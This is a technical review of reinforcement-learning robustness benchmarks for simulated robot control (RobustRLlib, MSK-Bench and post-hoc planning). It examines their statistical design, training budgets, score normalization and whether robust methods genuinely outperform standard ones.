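Some claims need no correction for multiple testing. To find the largest push a policy survives, the tester can test push sizes from smallest to largest, each at the 5% level, and stop at the first failure. The fixed order keeps the overall chance of a false claim at 5%. To claim that algorithm A beats B under every disturbance, the tester can also use the 5% level for each test, because every test must succeed to support the claim. This makes the claim hard to establish. Even if A is better under every disturbance and each of 24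 independent tests has an 80% chance of showing it, the chance that all of them do is about 0.5%.

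## What do current robustness benchmarks do, and do their findings agree?

Most current robustness benchmarks change a constant in the simulation, such as gravity or the robot's mass, for the whole episode. A common design is five training seeds with 20 episodes per condition. Methods built for robustness usually do somewhat better on average, but the size of the improvement differs between studies, and the best method varies with the task and the disturbance. Few benchmarks test a single push partway through an episode or an obstacle that was absent in training.

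### Recent designs compared

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) adds a planner to a trained policy and tests whether it then copes better with changed physics. *MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests controllers for a simulated human body moved by 416 muscles. RobustRLlib (Chen and colleagues) is the largest of the three, with 273 test conditions. Its tests on two more realistic robots follow different rules from its main comparison, so the table lists them separately.

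| | Herremans and colleagues | Ou and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, main comparison | Chen and colleagues, realistic robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Hopper, Reacher | 22 whole-body tasks, such as walking and squatting | 9 tasks, including locomotion, mazes and driving | Humanoid walking; an arm opening a drawer |
| Disturbance | Changed mass, friction, damping or motor gearing | Noisy actions or observations; changed muscle strength | Mostly changed gravity, body shape, motor strength or friction | Changed physics, delayed actions, noisy motor torques, pushes |
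| Does it act mid-episode? | No, set before the episode | Noise at every step; muscle strength fixed for the episode | Mostly fixed for the episode | For the humanoid, pushes every 5 seconds and noisy motor torques; otherwise mostly fixed |
| Starting states | A different random start for each episode | Set separately for each task | Same evaluation seed for every policy; distribution not stated | Not stated |
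| Episodes per condition | 20 | 50 | 20 | 128 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 1 in the released settings | 5 | 3 |
| Reported spread | 95% bootstrap interval | None for success or robustness | 95% bootstrap intervals for groups of methods | Standard deviation between seeds |

Two older tests chose different numbers of seeds and episodes. RRLS used ten training seeds and five episodes per test environment. Eysenbach and Levine, in their test with changed masses, used five seeds and 30 episodes and reported the standard deviation. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation is 600 between seeds and 800 within a policy, the RRLS design has a standard error of 221 from 50 episodes, while five seeds with 20 episodes each have a standard error of 280 from 100 episodes. One seed with 50 episodes has a standard error of 611, and the tester can't estimate that error from one policy's data.

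The rules for choosing a checkpoint also differ. In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues test the final checkpoint of every method except RFQI, for which they follow the method's original rule and use the best one. Ou and colleagues use the checkpoint with the highest average return for three of their four main methods, and the last checkpoint for the fourth, DepRL. SAC, one of the three, was tested every 200,000 training steps and reached its best walking return after 98.8 million, so its checkpoint was chosen from nearly 500. The final success rates come from a separate evaluation, which should remove most of the effect of a checkpoint being chosen for a lucky score. But DepRL is scored on its last checkpoint, which is a disadvantage if its performance fluctuated late in training.

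### How RobustRLlib scores a method

RobustRLlib contains 17 robust methods and six standard ones. Chen and colleagues reviewed six related libraries and benchmarks and counted no more than four robust methods evaluated in any of them. Their main comparison covers 14 robust methods and all six standard ones under 220 conditions. Half the conditions are for online methods, which learn by acting in the simulator, and half are for offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

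Each condition changes one factor and belongs to one of four levels of severity. In Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, level 1 multiplies gravity, body shape or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and level 4 by 0.6 or 1.4.

The levels are less regular in other tasks. In FetchReach, where a robot arm moves its hand to a target, level 1 multiplies the body-shape setting by 0.8 and level 2 multiplies it by 1.2, although both are 20% from normal. In the maze tasks, some levels are different kinds of attack on the robot's actions, with no common scale of size.

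To combine tasks with different rewards, Chen and colleagues convert each average return $\bar R$ into a score:

$$S(\bar R) = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

All methods and conditions on a given task use the same two anchors, $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. In Hopper they are −20 and 3,234, so one point equals about 33 units of return. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100. The final average gives each task equal weight.

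Fixed anchors can't change the ranking of methods within a task, but they affect how much each task contributes to the average. In CarRacing, a score of 100 corresponds to the return at which the task counts as solved. In LunarLander, it corresponds to a return of 137, which IQL, a standard offline method, achieves in the nominal environment. The usual threshold for solving LunarLander is 200, and using that as the anchor would shrink every gain on the task by 15%.

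### How much do the robust methods gain?

On average, the robust methods scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones at level 1 and 5.1 points more at level 4. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew.

This doesn't necessarily mean robust methods lose their value under severe disturbances, because a gap in points tends to shrink when all scores fall. If the standard methods averaged 80 points at level 1 and 40 at level 4, for example, the robust methods would be about 13% ahead at both levels.

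One robust method, DR-SAC (SAC with domain randomization), also had an easier test at level 1. On the three locomotion robots, its training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10%, and level 1 tests the ends of that range. This can explain only a little of the narrowing, because DR-SAC is one of 14 robust methods. If each counts equally, its advantage would have to shrink by 73 points to account for all of the narrowing.

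A bigger problem is that the two groups use different underlying algorithms. Chen and colleagues therefore also compare each robust method with the standard algorithm it was built on, if they tested that algorithm. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Group of robust methods | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over all six standard methods | Methods with a tested base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule or inputs | 5.5 [2.8, 8.3] | 9.5 [7.2, 11.8] | 3 |
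| Online, changed training environment | 6.6 [3.8, 9.6] | 9.6 [7.3, 11.8] | 2 |
| Offline, changed learning rule or inputs | 3.8 [0.8, 6.4] | 2.9 [1.3, 4.4] | 1 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 [−2.7, 2.1] | 7.6 [4.2, 11.1] | 1 |
| Offline, generated futures | 2.5 [−0.3, 4.9] | 9.8 [7.9, 11.7] | 3 |

The difference is clearest in the last row, where all three methods build on IQL. They beat the six standard methods by 9.8 points but IQL by only 2.5, so about three quarters of their apparent advantage came from IQL itself.

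The mix of online and offline methods may also inflate the headline gap. Six of the 14 robust methods learn online (43%), compared with two of the six standard methods (33%). If online methods scored 40 points more than offline methods for reasons unrelated to robustness, this difference alone would put the robust group about 4 points ahead.

The gains over a method's own base are therefore better evidence that robust training helps. They are clearly positive for the online methods and small or uncertain for most of the offline ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that offline methods gain less because the recorded data may not cover the disturbed situations, and because these methods update cautiously to avoid overestimating the value of actions missing from the data.

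The intervals come from resampling the training seeds separately for each method and task, correctly using the same draw for all of a task's conditions. With five seeds, such intervals are about 11% too narrow, but widening them by that much would still leave both online gains well above zero. The intervals cover only the variation from retraining the same methods on the same tasks, so a gain measured on one or two methods may not apply to others of the same kind.

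### Some methods trained for longer

In the online comparison, SAC-based methods trained for 1 million steps and most PPO-based methods trained for 2 million. ATLA and ATLA-SA, which train a PPO agent against an adversary that falsifies the agent's observations, trained for about 5 million.

Chen and colleagues justify training PPO for more steps than SAC by arguing that PPO learns less from each step. PPO also took less computing time. On Walker2d, 2 million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours, while 1 million steps of SAC took 1.6 hours. For ATLA, they used the method's published settings and note that its original paper also compared 5 million steps of ATLA with 2 million of PPO.

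The defence of PPO's budget is reasonable. The defence of ATLA's budget explains the imbalance but doesn't remove it, because PPO might also have become more robust with 5 million steps. Two of the three methods behind the 5.5-point gain are versions of ATLA, so longer training could account for part of that gain. Longer training can't account for the 6.6-point gain from changed training environments, because those methods had the same budgets as their base algorithms.

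Tuning may also have differed. PPO used the same learning rate on every task, while ATLA's learning rates and the strength of its adversary varied between Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. ATLA-SA also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which ordinary PPO lacks. Training PPO with the same memory, number of steps and amount of tuning would show how much the adversary contributes.

The methods that did best were also trained the longest. When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances, they tested only the strongest robust online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest robust offline method, RORL. RORL was trained for 3 million updates on four of the six offline tasks, compared with 1 million for most offline methods.

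### Does a method do best against the disturbance it was built for?

Chen and colleagues conclude that a method doesn't reliably do best against the kind of disturbance it was designed for. They tested this mostly on Hopper, with separate sets of disturbances to physics, observations, actions and timing. Among online methods, DR-SAC did best under changed physics and delayed actions, while ATLA-SA did best under false observations and altered actions.

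These results are less surprising than the conclusion implies. DR-SAC trains on varied physics and ATLA-SA on falsified observations, so each did best against the disturbance it was built for. Each also did best against a second kind, so the online results suggest that robustness can carry over to other disturbances. The offline results fit the conclusion better, because the best method varied with the kind of disturbance.

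When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances, ATLA-SA and RORL both scored less than half as much as in the nominal environment. In Hopper, delays alone reduced the score by about two thirds, because a hopping robot that reacts late falls over. In Pusher, moving the goal by 25 centimetres reduced the score by about a quarter.

However, the combined Pusher test may include conditions that are impossible for any policy. It samples the arm's link masses from 0.03 to 32 times normal and its joint damping from 0.02 to 1,800 times normal. At the highest damping, the arm may be unable to push the puck to the goal, so some of the loss may have been unavoidable.

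The ranking also depends on what counts as success. In the drawer task, DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes under conditions outside the training range. SPiDR-PPO, which also penalises unsafe behaviour, stayed within its joint strain limit in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO never did.

### Adding robustness after training

Herremans and colleagues avoid unequal training by comparing each policy with itself. They train a policy together with a model that predicts what the simulator will do next. At test time, a planner uses the model to predict several steps ahead and improve the policy's next action. An adversary makes the planner cautious by shifting each predicted state slightly in the direction that most lowers its predicted value.

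The experiments changed torso mass and friction in Hopper, and joint damping and motor gearing in Reacher. The Hopper changes followed Pinto and colleagues' choices so that the disturbances couldn't be picked to suit the method. The cautious planner lost less performance than the original policy in every test. The experiments also included an ordinary planner without the adversary. In Reacher, it accounted for a good part of the improvement, so the gain there came partly from planning in general.

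This design can detect small effects with only five seeds, because a policy that trained badly lowers both scores. Suppose the policies' average returns have a standard deviation of 600, but the improvement from the planner has a standard deviation of 200. The standard error of the average improvement is then 200/√5 = 89, compared with 379 for two separately trained groups of five. Herremans and colleagues plot a separate interval for each method, so their plot doesn't show how precisely they measured the improvement.

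The amount of caution also matters. In Hopper with a changed torso mass, allowing the adversary larger shifts improved performance up to a point, but the largest setting made it worse.

### One trained policy on each of 22 tasks

MSK-Bench shows that the ranking of algorithms can depend on the measure. Ou and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task with each of four algorithms. DynSyn-SAC, which controls related muscles in groups, had the highest average success rate, at 52.0%, followed by DepRL at 48.4%. But DepRL had the higher average robustness score, at 43.7 compared with 41.6 for DynSyn-SAC. SAC and PPO were far behind on both measures.

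These differences are too small to rank the top two. Across the 22 tasks, the gap in success rate between DynSyn-SAC and DepRL ranged from 78 points in DynSyn-SAC's favour to 100 points in DepRL's. If the tasks are treated as a sample of possible tasks, the average gap of 3.6 points has a standard error of about 11. With one training seed per task, it's also unclear which of the large gaps would recur in a second training run. Ou and colleagues say their results don't imply statistical dominance.

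The robustness score is the area under the curve of success rate against disturbance size, so a policy can score well by doing well without a disturbance. The running task is an example. When the strength of each muscle varied at random by up to a set percentage, the success rates were:

| Largest change in muscle strength | DynSyn-SAC | DepRL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% |
| 5% | 88% | 16% |
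| 10% | 2% | 12% |
| 15% | 2% | 8% |
| 20% | 0% | 2% |

The areas are 35 for DynSyn-SAC and 13 for DepRL. DynSyn-SAC is clearly better up to 5%, but it almost always fails at 10%, where DepRL still succeeds occasionally. An engineer who expects muscle strength to vary by 10% would judge the two methods very differently from the curve than from the score.

A test with no disturbance can also differ from the training conditions. DepRL's walking policy succeeded in 64% of episodes with the noise from its training environment, but in only 28%, 34% and 40% at the zero-disturbance points of the three robustness tests. The nominal environment in a robustness test should include any noise that was present in training, because removing it also changes the conditions.

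For squatting, the same DepRL policy scored 44%, 24% and 46% at the zero-disturbance points of the three curves. With 50 episodes per point, a spread this large can arise by chance among so many results. Running the zero-disturbance test once with 150 episodes and using the result for all three curves would reduce the standard error from about 7 percentage points to 4.

### Why another study could find no advantage

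In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) found that standard algorithms were about as robust as purpose-built ones. This appears to contradict Chen and colleagues' findings, but both could be correct.

Sample size is one possible explanation. RobustRLlib's 6.6-point gain is an average over two methods and six tasks, and its interval extends about 3 points either side. That width, with an allowance for the bootstrap being too narrow, implies that the scores of policies from different training seeds had a standard deviation of about 9 points on a typical task. With that spread, a comparison of two algorithms on one task with five seeds each would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 18 points, but only about an 18% chance of detecting one of 6.6 points. A small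 study could therefore easily find no clear difference even if the robust method were better.

The choice of baseline could matter just as much. A robust method built on a weak algorithm can improve on that algorithm and still lose to a strong standard one. In the IQL results, a strong base instead made the robust methods look more effective than they were. The studies also differ in tasks, disturbances and settings, any of which could change the result.

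How methods rank can also depend on whether they are compared on average or worst-case performance. In RRLS, RARL did better than ordinary TD3 in the worst case but worse on average. RobustRLlib's main scores are averages, although some of its methods train for the worst case. A version of RARL built on PPO appears to be one of the two methods that produced its average gain of 6.6 points. The base algorithm, the range of disturbances or the other method in the pair could explain why RARL's average results differ between the two benchmarks.

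Five seeds per method are enough for some of RobustRLlib's conclusions because those conclusions combine results from many methods and tasks. If offline policies vary as much as online ones, the 10.3-point and 5.1-point gaps each have a standard error of about one point, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the narrowing. Five seeds are much weaker evidence for which method is best on Hopper against one kind of disturbance. In that comparison, differences of less than about 18 points are provisional.

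### Pushes and obstacles are still rare

Only two of RobustRLlib's 264 single-disturbance conditions are pushes. Both apply the same repeated 60-newton push to Hopper's torso, one for online methods and the other for offline methods. None of the 264 adds an obstacle. MSK-Bench has hurdles, stairs and poles, but its policies train with them, so these obstacles test whether a policy has learned the task, not how it copes with an unexpected object. Herremans and colleagues change only physical constants.

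Results for changed constants may not carry over to sudden events. A heavier torso affects every step, so a policy with a memory, such as ATLA-SA, has time to detect the change and adjust. A push that lasts a tenth of a second may be over before the policy can respond, so recovery depends on how well it handles unusual positions and speeds. An obstacle may require a different route, and training for a heavier robot doesn't reward a policy for learning one. The most direct evidence on obstacles here still comes from Eysenbach and Levine's experiments with blocks and from SMERL.

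RobustRLlib's software could already run a single-push test. If the interval between pushes equals the episode's time limit and the first push can come at any step, every episode that runs to the limit contains one push at a random time.
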